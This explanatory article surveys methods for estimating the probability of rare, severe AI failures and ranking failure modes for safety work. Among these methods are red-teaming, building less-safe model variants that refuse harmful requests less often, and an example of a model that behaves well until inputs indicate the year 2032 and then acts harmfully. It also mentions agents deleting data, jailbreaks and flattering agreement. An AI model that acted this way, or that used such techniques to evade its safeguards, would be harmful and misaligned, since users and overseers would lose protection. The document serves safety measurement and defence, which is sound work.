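# Using estimates of rare, severe AI failures to decide where safety work is spent

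## What rare severe behaviours are and why their probability bears on safety work

A rare severe behaviour of an AI model is an output or action that does serious damage but occurs so seldom that ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. Most research on the subject concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, which are language models that also run code, edit files or send messages on a user's behalf. A language model generates text by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from weighted options, so the same request can go well a hundred thousand times and badly once. Since 2024 several research groups have worked out ways to estimate the probability of such events from a practical number of test runs. Some of them suggest that a developer with more known problems than its staff can handle could use the estimates to decide which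 to work on first.

### Terms

A *failure mode* is one kind of unwanted behaviour that a developer can work on separately. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give examples for AI agents, such as leaking the keys that programs use to reach online services, deleting important databases and installing a malicious software package. One way they distinguish failure modes is to count a failure as new if the fixes already in place for earlier failures would not have dealt with it. This helps when dividing up safety work, because each failure mode then needs work of its own. For example, if a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of holiday photographs and it deletes pictures the user wanted to keep, the failure mode is deleting wanted files.

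*Severity* is how bad an instance of the failure is, on a stated scale. For the photographs, it could be the number of pictures lost for good. A *tail probability* is the very small probability that the behaviour is at least as severe as a stated threshold, such as the chance that one tidying session destroys 1,000 photographs or more. "Tail" refers to the thin far end of a probability distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines its target this way, with a severity score, a threshold and the probability of reaching it. Some failures have no useful scale. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent whose combination of commands deletes important data. This either happens or doesn't, so the tail probability is just the probability of the event.

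A *reference distribution* is the stated population of inputs over which someone measures a tail probability. For the photographs, it could be every tidying request that users sent last month. If the developer instead uses requests from people trying to trick the agent, the probability changes although the model is the same. A claim that a model deletes files "once in a million uses" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of uses. The population can also be a single prompt. Yang and colleagues, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, hold the prompt fixed and ask how often random variation in the model's output produces a failure.

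The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as the failure. For the photographs, a short script could compare the changes to the folder with what the user asked for. For harmful text, the judge is often another language model. Angell and colleagues use one that scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 or above as harmful. A different cut-off would give a different probability. A judge's mistakes also distort the estimate more as the failure gets rarer. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless outputs will raise about 100 false alarms over a million outputs, which might contain only one real failure.

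### Why rarity is no comfort at scale

Developers test their models on far fewer inputs than the models later receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and real use at billions of queries a day. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, of the same title, gives the example of a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safety training) that fails in thousands of test attempts but works after a million real ones.

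If a failure has probability e on each use, a single use passes without it with probability 1 − e. Over n independent uses, all of them pass with probability (1 − e)^n. The failure therefore occurs at least once with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n.

If each of n = one million independent trials has a probability e = one in a million of failure, the expected number of failures is ne, which is exactly one. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − e)^n. For small e, (1 − e)^n is very close to exp(−ne), here exp(−1) or about 0.37, so the chance is about 63%. Angell and colleagues use the same figures but conflate the two quantities, writing the probability as approximately ne = 1. That approximation is accurate only when ne is well below one.

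| Uses (n), with e = one in a million | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 1 billion | practically certain | 1,000 |

The chance of at least one occurrence is the natural measure when a single occurrence would be a catastrophe. It is less useful for comparing failure modes, because it can be close to 100% for failures with very different rates. Over a billion uses, a one-in-a-million failure and a one-in-a-hundred-million failure are both nearly certain to happen at least once, but the developer should expect about 1,000 cases of the first and only ten of the second.

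The formula assumes that all uses are equally risky and independent. Jones and colleagues drop the assumption of equal risk by giving each query i its own probability p_i and computing 1 − ∏(1 − p_i). In their experiments, this combined probability could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the harmful output. If failures were not independent and always affected 100 uses at once, because of a shared software fault for instance, the expected number of failures over a million uses would still be one, but the chance of seeing any would drop to about 1%.

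The same arithmetic limits what a test with no failures can establish. A failure with a true probability of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests, yet it would occur about 3,000 times in a million uses. Much larger tests have the same limit for rarer failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used a new model to generate the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. They concede that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula, that failure has a little under a 10% chance of appearing in the simulation.

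### Why average scores and red-team finds cannot rank failure modes

If a model passes 990 of 1,000 test prompts, the ten failures are almost certainly common ones, since a failure that occurs once in a million prompts has a 0.1% chance of appearing in the test at all. The test would almost always record zero for that failure and for one that occurs once in a hundred million prompts, so it can't distinguish two problems that differ a hundredfold in frequency. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the general point that when losses have a long tail, the mean does not summarise what one wants to know.

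An average can hide rare failures, as measurements by Angell and colleagues show. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered harmfully 1.6% of the time and so looked equally safe. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The study used only harmful requests, and it compared models, whereas a developer dividing effort would compare failure modes. The same problem can arise with failure modes, because equal scores on a small sample are compatible with quite different rates of rare failure.

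Harder tests can still misrank how common failures are in ordinary use. OpenAI keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On these, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers 16.9% of the time in the violence category and 6.7% of the time in the sexual-content category. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues found the opposite order, with 13.7 violence failures per 100,000 responses and 110.2 sexual-content failures. A developer who ranked the two categories by test score would have put violence first, although its failures were about one-eighth as common in traffic. Severity might justify that order, but the test score is not evidence that it does.

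Red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, finds failures that random testing would miss. But Yang and colleagues point out that finding an input that causes a failure does not by itself establish how often the failure occurs, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction. Suppose one red-teamer gets a model to reveal a private address by typing sixty characters of nonsense that no user will type, and a colleague gets the address with an ordinary question about a neighbour. Each files one report, although only the second failure is likely to occur in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues add that red-teaming can miss a behaviour entirely if the search looks in the wrong place or stops too early.

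Schemes for prioritising red-teaming findings do not necessarily account for how often users send the requests that cause the failures. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, ranks each finding by a weighted sum of its severity, "blast radius", reproducibility and the judge's confidence, with no separate term for how common that kind of request is.

Frequency matters because the failures on a developer's list vary widely in both severity and how often they occur. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of risks from language models, lists rare but fatal advice from an AI medical adviser alongside students' widespread use of ChatGPT for homework, a mild harm. The review calls for frequency data but does not try to collect any. Risk managers commonly multiply severity by likelihood, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) applies this rule to faults in AI benchmarks.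 However, it sets every likelihood at 1 until someone has applied a fix, so each fault's initial score is just its severity.

### The proposal and where it comes from

A developer has to divide up researchers' time, data for training models to behave differently, red-teaming, monitoring after release (often by people), and the compute that all of this uses. These resources are not freely interchangeable, and measurement uses them too. Angell and colleagues needed 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests, or more than three million responses per model, to get reference values by brute force. Li and colleagues note that developers must weigh the time and resources that more testing takes against the additional failure modes that less testing would leave undiscovered at release.

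Researchers were trying to estimate rare AI failures before chatbots were widely used. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reported that random testing could use more compute than an agent's entire training before finding a single failure, and used estimates of failure probability to pick the most reliable agent from a set. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposed that better estimates of rare failures could help check a trained model and potentially reduce the risk during training. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) then made estimating very small probabilities in language models a defined research task.

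In 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, extrapolated from small tests to forecast rare failures in large deployments. They want developers to "proactively anticipate and patch rare failures" before release. Their argument supports early warning, but it doesn't establish which of several forecast failures a developer should patch first. They tested only a narrower allocation decision, which was choosing which of two models should write the attack prompts in a red-teaming exercise with a fixed compute budget.

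In 2026, papers moved from using estimates of rare failures as warnings to using them to rank safety work. Yang and colleagues write that only quantitative estimates allow developers to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, direct fixes to where they are most needed and assign people to manual oversight. In September, Eshra and colleagues named "prioritizing alignment effort" as a use of their tail estimates, alignment being the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. They cite Jones and colleagues in support, although that earlier paper argues for forecasting and patching and does not propose an order of priority. Eshra and colleagues leave mitigation out of scope. Their experiments measure probabilities but do not test whether a developer who set priorities by these estimates would end up with a safer model than one who followed expert judgement or fixed the worst-looking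 failures.

Such a test would have to cover several steps. The developer first estimates a tail probability for each failure mode. Each estimate depends on the choice of inputs, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating theirs as the failure rates users will see after release. The developer then converts these estimates into shares of effort, which requires other information, such as how much harm each failure does and how far a month's work would reduce it. Failure modes that nobody has named get no share, which is why Li and colleagues estimate a different quantity, the chance that the next output will fail in a way not yet seen.

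Eshra and colleagues sketch a loop in which the developer finds the region of inputs where the model fails, uses samples from that region to target the failure in training, and then estimates the probability of the same event again. The second estimate may be less trustworthy than the first. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) treats the shape of a model's tail as a property that training can change, and a forecast that was accurate for the old shape may be wrong for the new one.

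## How very small failure probabilities are estimated

To rank failure modes by probability, a developer needs an estimate for each one. Counting failures in ordinary runs gives the most trustworthy estimate if there are enough runs to find some. Other methods can estimate rarer failures with the same amount of testing by running a version of the model that fails more often, extrapolating a trend, or using the model's internal activity. Each adds an assumption that can be wrong.

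### Direct sampling

In direct sampling, the developer runs the model N times on inputs from the reference distribution, has the judge mark each output, and divides the number of failures by N. Anyone who can run the model can do this, including an outside auditor with no access to its weights (the model's learned numbers). Williams and colleagues used direct sampling on realistic inputs when they simulated past ChatGPT conversations.

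If the true failure probability is p, the fraction of failures among N independently sampled responses is right on average, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For small p, the relative error is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. Ten expected failures give a relative error of about 32%, and 100 give about 10%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of responses needed to reliably estimate a probability near one in 100,000 at around a million, which would contain about ten failures. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability with a 10% relative error takes about 100 million responses.

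If a model fails ten times in 10,000 runs, the estimated failure rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval is still wide, from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues use this example to caution readers about their own reference values, although their paper misprints the upper end as 0.018%, which is below the estimate.

If N test runs produce no failures, they still give an upper bound on p, the probability of failure per run. The chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p gives Np ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure.

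These bounds are of little use for ranking failure modes, because they depend only on the amount of testing. Suppose a developer tests 19 failure modes 10,000 times each and a twentieth 1,000 times, and sees no failures. The bound for the twentieth is 0.3%, ten times higher than for the others. A developer who ranked by these bounds would direct effort to the twentieth only because it had been tested less.

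### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces the model under test with a source that fails much more often, and then corrects for the replacement. For one fixed prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes response x, let q(x) be the probability that the source writes it, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts x as a failure and 0 if not. The failure probability is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) doesn't change the sum, but it turns it into an average over the source's responses:

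P(failure) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

The developer therefore draws k responses x₁, …, x_k from the source and computes

(1/k) · Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of the response. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a response, and the product of these is the probability of the whole response. The developer can therefore calculate p(x) and q(x) by passing the finished response through both models.

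Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 responses and the source gives it once in ten. Among 1,000 responses from the source, about 100 contain the answer, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives about one in 100,000, which matches the original model's rate. Direct sampling would need about ten million responses to find 100 failures.

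The correction works only for failures that the source can produce. For example, an agent might destroy a user's photographs either by deleting the folder or by overwriting it, each once in 100,000 sessions. If the source often deletes folders but never overwrites them, the estimate will settle at one in 100,000, half the true figure, and more runs of the source won't reveal the error.

A source that produces a failure too seldom is nearly as bad. If the original model produces a failure once in 1,000 runs and the source produces it once in a million, the failure will be absent from 1,000 runs of the source 99.9% of the time, and the estimate will be zero. In the other 0.1% of cases, the failure appears with a weight of 1,000, and the estimate is 100%. The estimator is unbiased, because its average over many repetitions is the correct 0.1%, but a developer who runs the procedure once will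 almost certainly get zero.

Angell and colleagues make their sources by altering the original model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it, so that it refuses less often. A stronger alteration produces more failures but moves the source further from the original, which makes the importance weights more erratic. To limit this, they can blend the source's token probabilities with the original's at every step, so that any response the original could write remains possible, and they can let the altered model write only the opening of a response before the original takes over. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the alteration and the settings for both safeguards, looking for the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

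They tested the method on the five models and 313 harmful requests from their brute-force runs. With 1,000 responses per request, most of the importance-sampling estimates agreed closely with direct estimates from 10,000. Across their experiments, they report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that probability, 500 directly sampled responses would contain no failures about 95% of the time. They also tested two other failure modes, flattering agreement with the user and made-up facts, using 20 innocent but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

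The agreement has been shown for only part of the range of the method's estimates. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 direct responses contained no failure, so the comparison stops at about one in 10,000, where the reference value is based on a single observed failure. The method also gives much lower estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Microsoft's Phi-4 model on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. At that rate, two trillion direct responses would contain only about ten failures on average.

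The estimate for that request can also change greatly with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and without trying to trick the model being tested. On Phi-4, the worst rewrite of the gender request had an estimated 0.15% probability of producing a harmful answer, about 300 million times the original figure. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%. When they sampled directly from the rewrites with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared after fewer attempts, so the shifts are not just noise in the estimator. Users will phrase the same request in many ways, so a tail probability for one prompt is weak evidence about a failure mode.

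The method requires access to the model's parameters, so usually only the developer and people working with openly available models can use it. Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. Their formula for longer conversations multiplies the weights of successive replies, which could make the estimates much less stable. If each reply's weight can differ from its typical value by a factor of two, the weight of a ten-reply conversation can differ by a factor of about 1,000.

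Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble sampling, draws every token from the original model rather than a separate source, but uses more of its computation on responses that seem to be heading towards a failure. It starts N responses, each with a weight of 1/N, and pauses them at checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it sorts the unfinished responses into bins by how likely they seem to end in failure, which it estimates partly from the model's internal activity. It then copies responses in bins that have few and drops some from bins that have many, while keeping each bin's total weight the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that the judge counts as failures.

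For example, suppose 98 of 100 responses look harmless at a checkpoint and two look worrying. The method then generates 50 continuations from each group. The worrying group has a total weight of 0.02, so each of its 50 continuations carries a weight of 0.0004. If five of them end in failure and no other continuation does, the estimate is 0.002, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. The choice affects only how much the estimate varies, so bad bins make the method less efficient. The developer can also reuse the same responses if the definition of the failure changes, such as when the severity threshold is raised, whereas a source built for the old definition may cover the new one poorly. The method can still return zero, because it can only copy a worrying beginning after the original model has written one.

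Some estimated probabilities are too small for anyone to check by counting. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and uses 8 million generated texts to study properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion. According to Angell and colleagues, those experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, not harmful behaviour. They show that the sampling can reach probabilities this low in a small model, but a developer would have to trust the method to accept a safety estimate that small.

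### Extrapolation

Extrapolation measures failures where they are common enough to measure and extends the trend to where they are too rare. Jones and colleagues extend a trend across queries. They call the probability that a single query produces a failure its elicitation probability, and use a test set of m queries to estimate the highest elicitation probability among a much larger set of n queries after release.

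They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ, known as the survival function. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the upper end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the survival function is close to a straight line at high scores:

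log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The last line of the paper's derivation has log n − b, which is a sign error. Since a is negative, the highest score grows linearly with log n. Converting that score back into a probability gives exp(−exp(−Q(n))) for the worst of n queries.

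A line is fitted to the ten highest scores in the test set and then extended to larger numbers of queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the Gumbel assumption, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 1.7%, even though no query in the test set came near that level.

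Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models and 100,000 generated queries per substance. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so that ordinary queries influence the forecast for extreme ones. For the worst query, Jones and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the bell curve. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

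Other quantities were easier to forecast. Forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set level were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one response were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude when made from a test set of 1,000.

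Most of these tests measured the probability that the model writes one particular sentence or keyword, because a developer can compute that without repeated sampling. This is only a stand-in for the behaviour, since a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled responses repeatedly and looked for a keyword anywhere in the text. The worst-query forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. However, the test used at most 500 responses per query, so it left out very small elicitation probabilities. Angell and colleagues propose using importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities accurately for such forecasts. They measured 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests and used the results to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good agreement.

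The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate can leave a dangerous failure mode near the bottom of the list. The Gumbel forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecasts. The Gumbel forecasts tend to be slightly too high, and this bias grows the further they extrapolate. Two failure modes forecast over different distances would therefore have different amounts of bias.

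When Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose between two models for red-teaming, they picked the better one in 63% of 223 settings. Always picking the model that was better more often would have been right in 54%. When the two options actually differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. This suggests that the method can detect large differences but does not help much with small ones. The researchers extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the measured queries and assumed that users would keep sending the same kinds of queries. The ten queries used to fit the line can also vary considerably from one test set to the next.

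In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) hold the prompt fixed and extrapolate a trend across models. They start from Qwen 3 4B, a small open model with about four billion weights, and a less safe variant of it that often complies with harmful requests. At each token, they blend the two models' scores for the possible next tokens. A parameter α sets the mixture, from 0 for the variant alone to 1 for the original alone. In their experiments, once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. They measure the rate at values of α where failures are common, fit a line to its logarithm, and extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate. For example, if a prompt gets compliance 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, the rate falls by a factor of ten for each 0.2 increase in α, and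 the estimate for the original model is one in 10,000.

To check the method, they took harmful requests that got no compliant answer in 100 runs of the original model and split them into those that got at least one in 100,000 runs and those that got none. They then measured how well each estimator could tell the two groups apart. Their extrapolation did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling. However, the importance sampling in this comparison drew directly from the less safe variant, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to steady the weights.

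The score that Pernice and Aranguri report is the chance that a request from the group with failures gets a higher estimate than a request from the other group, so it measures how well the estimates sort requests. An estimator that put every probability 1,000 times too high would get the same score as a perfect one. Such an error would distort a ranking of failure modes only if its size differed between them, and the experiment covered only one failure mode, compliance with harmful requests. The procedure may also overestimate probabilities. It stops collecting points at the first setting of α where no failure appears, so near that limit it keeps counts that are high by chance and drops the zeros, which would tend to flatten the line. Pernice and Aranguri don't report whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. They do say that the straight line is only an observed regularity and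 may not hold elsewhere.

They suggest that the same procedure would work for any test with a pass or fail result, including whole red-teaming pipelines. It would still need a variant of the model in which the failure is common. For harmful requests, variants that refuse less are easy to obtain. These wouldn't help with an agent that accidentally deletes photographs the user wanted, because that failure doesn't involve refusal. The developer would need to build a different variant, and without one the procedure couldn't produce an estimate for that failure mode.

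### Estimation from a model's internals

All of these methods require observed failures, either in the original model or in a variant. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, aim to calculate the probability from the model's internal activity instead, without observing any failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton, is the main experimental test of this idea.

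Wu and Hilton used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, where a layer is one stage of the model's processing. They fed each model random strings of tokens from eight simple sources, such as English words or fragments of computer code, drawing the token at each position independently. They counted it as a "failure" when the model's top choice for the next token was a particular token chosen in advance. For each model and source, they picked 256 such tokens whose true probability of being the top choice was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each estimator could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, too few for most of the events to appear even once in direct sampling.

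Two of the estimators are forms of importance sampling that change the inputs but not the model. To favour inputs likely to produce the chosen token, both use the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. One adjusts each position separately. The other moves step by step from one whole input to another, so it can account for combinations of tokens that matter together.

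The main estimator that uses the model's internals, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the list of numbers inside the model just before it outputs a token. It splits each list into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then pairs the first part from every run with the second part from every other run. With 65,536 runs, this gives over four billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. If extreme values of the two parts never occur together, the method still pairs them and counts outputs that the model would never give.

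Both kinds of importance sampling beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat direct sampling. A simpler estimator based on the model's internals, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score, barely beat a constant guess. The position-by-position version of importance sampling did better on the smaller models, and the step-by-step version did better on the larger ones.

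This order depends partly on how one scores mistakes. Wu and Hilton used the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of about 6.7, and one ten times too high gives about 1.4. An estimate of zero would give an infinite loss, so they adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have for a real failure mode.

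Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison without that adjustment. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest events, because they never found an input that triggered them. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but came out too high, most of all for the rarest events. They added a method of their own that also works on the internal numbers but reaches the rare event in stages. It estimates the chance of getting part of the way, then the chance of getting further from there, and multiplies. Six stages that one case in ten passes give one in a million. (Engineers know a close relative of this technique as subset simulation.)

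The staged method was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but its errors varied more from one token to another and included some severe underestimates. When Parulekar and Liu scored errors in both directions about equally, the staged method did better on the one- and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Heavy penalties on underestimates make sense for a team that only wants to avoid missing a catastrophe. They are a poor basis for choosing an estimator to divide effort, because a method that exaggerates the rarest failures most will shift effort towards them and away from more common ones.

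ARC prefers methods that use a model's internals, even though importance sampling performed best in ARC's own experiment. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* argues that importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, a model might compute a hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that no known method can work backwards from the result. Finding an input that gives one particular result is then infeasible, but the probability of that result is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

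Hilton (2025), in a talk titled *Low probability estimation*, gives an example closer to AI safety. Suppose a model behaves well until the news articles it reads indicate that the year is 2032, and then does something harmful. Testers could write fake articles from 2032, but a capable model might detect the inconsistencies. An estimator with access to the model's internals might instead identify three components that each respond to a different sign of the date, and find that the harmful action follows when all three are active. It could then estimate how often all three would be active together across many randomised articles, even if no single test article was convincing. ARC also hopes to use such estimates in training.

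Hilton says the group has since turned to theory, working on simple networks with random weights. The work is guided by a conjecture that methods exploiting a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Parulekar and Liu cite a 2026 result in which such methods outperformed sampling on wide random networks, including for some rare events. Those networks were untrained, so the result does not show whether the approach works on a trained language model.

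*Low Probability Estimation*, a former ARC researcher's essay on ARC's research programme, argues that the information needed to estimate such probabilities often lies in the world and can't be found inside the model. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, and each of these properties occurs in two of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would coincide in about eight of every trillion prompts. If the three properties always occurred together, they would coincide in two of every 10,000, which is 25 million times as often. The model's weights may not contain the information needed to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

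According to the essay, ARC answers that the estimate need only reflect what the model itself "knows" about such connections. The researcher thinks this could be a reasonable standard but says that a year at ARC did not make its meaning clear. The standard would also be little help in predicting everyday misbehaviour, since a model probably has no knowledge, in any sense, of how often users will trigger it. The researcher also asks how anyone could calculate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes a long reply ending in a death threat, since a reply can reach that ending in countless unrelated ways.

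The objection about the inputs seems decisive against using the method to rank failure modes, unless the developer combines it with a realistic sample of what users send. The objection is weaker against Hilton's example, where the aim is to discover that a harmful mechanism exists and the exact frequency matters less. So far, estimation from internals has been tested only on single tokens, random inputs and models of up to four layers.

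### Which estimates can be compared

A ranking makes sense only if its numbers measure the same thing. Importance sampling on a fixed prompt gives the chance of failure per response to that prompt. A Gumbel forecast can give the failure probability of the worst prompt in 100,000. If a developer uses importance sampling for leaked addresses and a Gumbel forecast of this kind for deleted photographs, the estimate for photographs may be larger only because it describes the worst prompt.

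Biases can also reorder a list of failure modes when the estimates all measure the same quantity. Suppose one estimator overstates the frequency of address leaks by a factor of ten and another understates the frequency of deletions by a factor of ten. Deletions would then appear as common as leaks even if they were 100 times as common. Using one estimator throughout reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a less safe variant may cover one failure mode well and another hardly at all. The last column of the table assumes that the developer uses the same reference distribution and similarly accurate judges for every failure mode.

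| Estimator | Access needed | Smallest probability checked against brute force | Known bias | Comparable across failure modes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Ability to run the model | Is itself the brute-force method; about 10/N for a 32% error | None on average, but usually returns zero well below 1/N | Yes, if each has produced several failures; zero counts can't be ranked |
| Importance sampling from a less safe variant | Weights of the model | About 1 in 10,000 per response | None on average; a single estimate is usually too low if the variant covers the failure poorly | Only if the variant covers each failure mode well |
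| Gumbel-tail forecast | Output probabilities, or many responses per query | About 1 in 100,000 queries, for the share above a set level | Slightly high, more so over longer forecasts | Roughly, for the same quantity and forecast length; small differences are unreliable |
| Extrapolation from a less safe variant | Token scores from the model and the variant | About 1 in 100,000 per response, for sorting prompts only | Not reported; may lean high | Untested |
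| Importance sampling over inputs | Gradients and an exact description of the inputs | About 1 in a billion, in models of up to four layers | Often returns zero for the rarest events | Not yet for real failure modes |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Internal activity at the last layer | About 1 in a billion, in models of up to four layers | Too high, most of all for the rarest events | Not yet for real failure modes |

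## How the choice of test inputs changes the ranking of failure modes

Two teams could run the same estimator on the same model and still rank its failure modes differently, because they tested it on different inputs. For one failure mode, let D(x) be the share of the reference distribution that input x makes up, and let M(y | x) be the probability that the model answers x with output y. Let J(x, y) be 1 if the judge counts the output as that failure and 0 if not. The failure probability is then

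p = Σ D(x) · M(y | x) · J(x, y),

summed over all inputs and outputs. Only M belongs to the model. A tail probability therefore describes a model, an input population and a judge together, and a change in any of them can reorder a list of failure modes.

Suppose an assistant receives only two kinds of input: requests to tidy photographs and garbled text that users paste by accident. It deletes photographs the user wanted to keep in one in 100,000 tidying sessions, and it answers one in 1,000 pieces of garbled text with a reply that never ends. If 5% of the inputs are garbled, endless replies are about five times as common as deletions. If 0.1% are garbled, deletions are about ten times as common. The order switches when garbled text makes up about 1% of the inputs, even though the model stays the same.

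### Constructed inputs

RareTrap, the method that Eshra and colleagues introduced in September 2026, shows how large this effect can be, because anyone who uses it has to build the input population first. The method needs a surrogate, which is a second language model that supplies the material for the prompts. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its embedding, which can be pictured as a point in space. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and turns them into 40 points in the surrogate's embedding space, one for each position in the prompt. The point for position ℓ is

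e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z.

z is the list of 200 random numbers, and μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's embeddings. R_ℓ rotates z differently for each position, and Q maps the result into the larger embedding space. At each position, RareTrap picks the token whose embedding is nearest to the resulting point. It then joins the 40 tokens as text to form the prompt. The researchers draw Q and the rotations at random once and keep them fixed, so a given z always produces the same prompt.

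The resulting prompts are strings of characters from several writing systems, with no clear request. Because the model under test receives only text, the method also works on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through an API (a connection for other programs). The openly available models in the experiments always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt had one response, and the failure probability came entirely from the choice of prompt.

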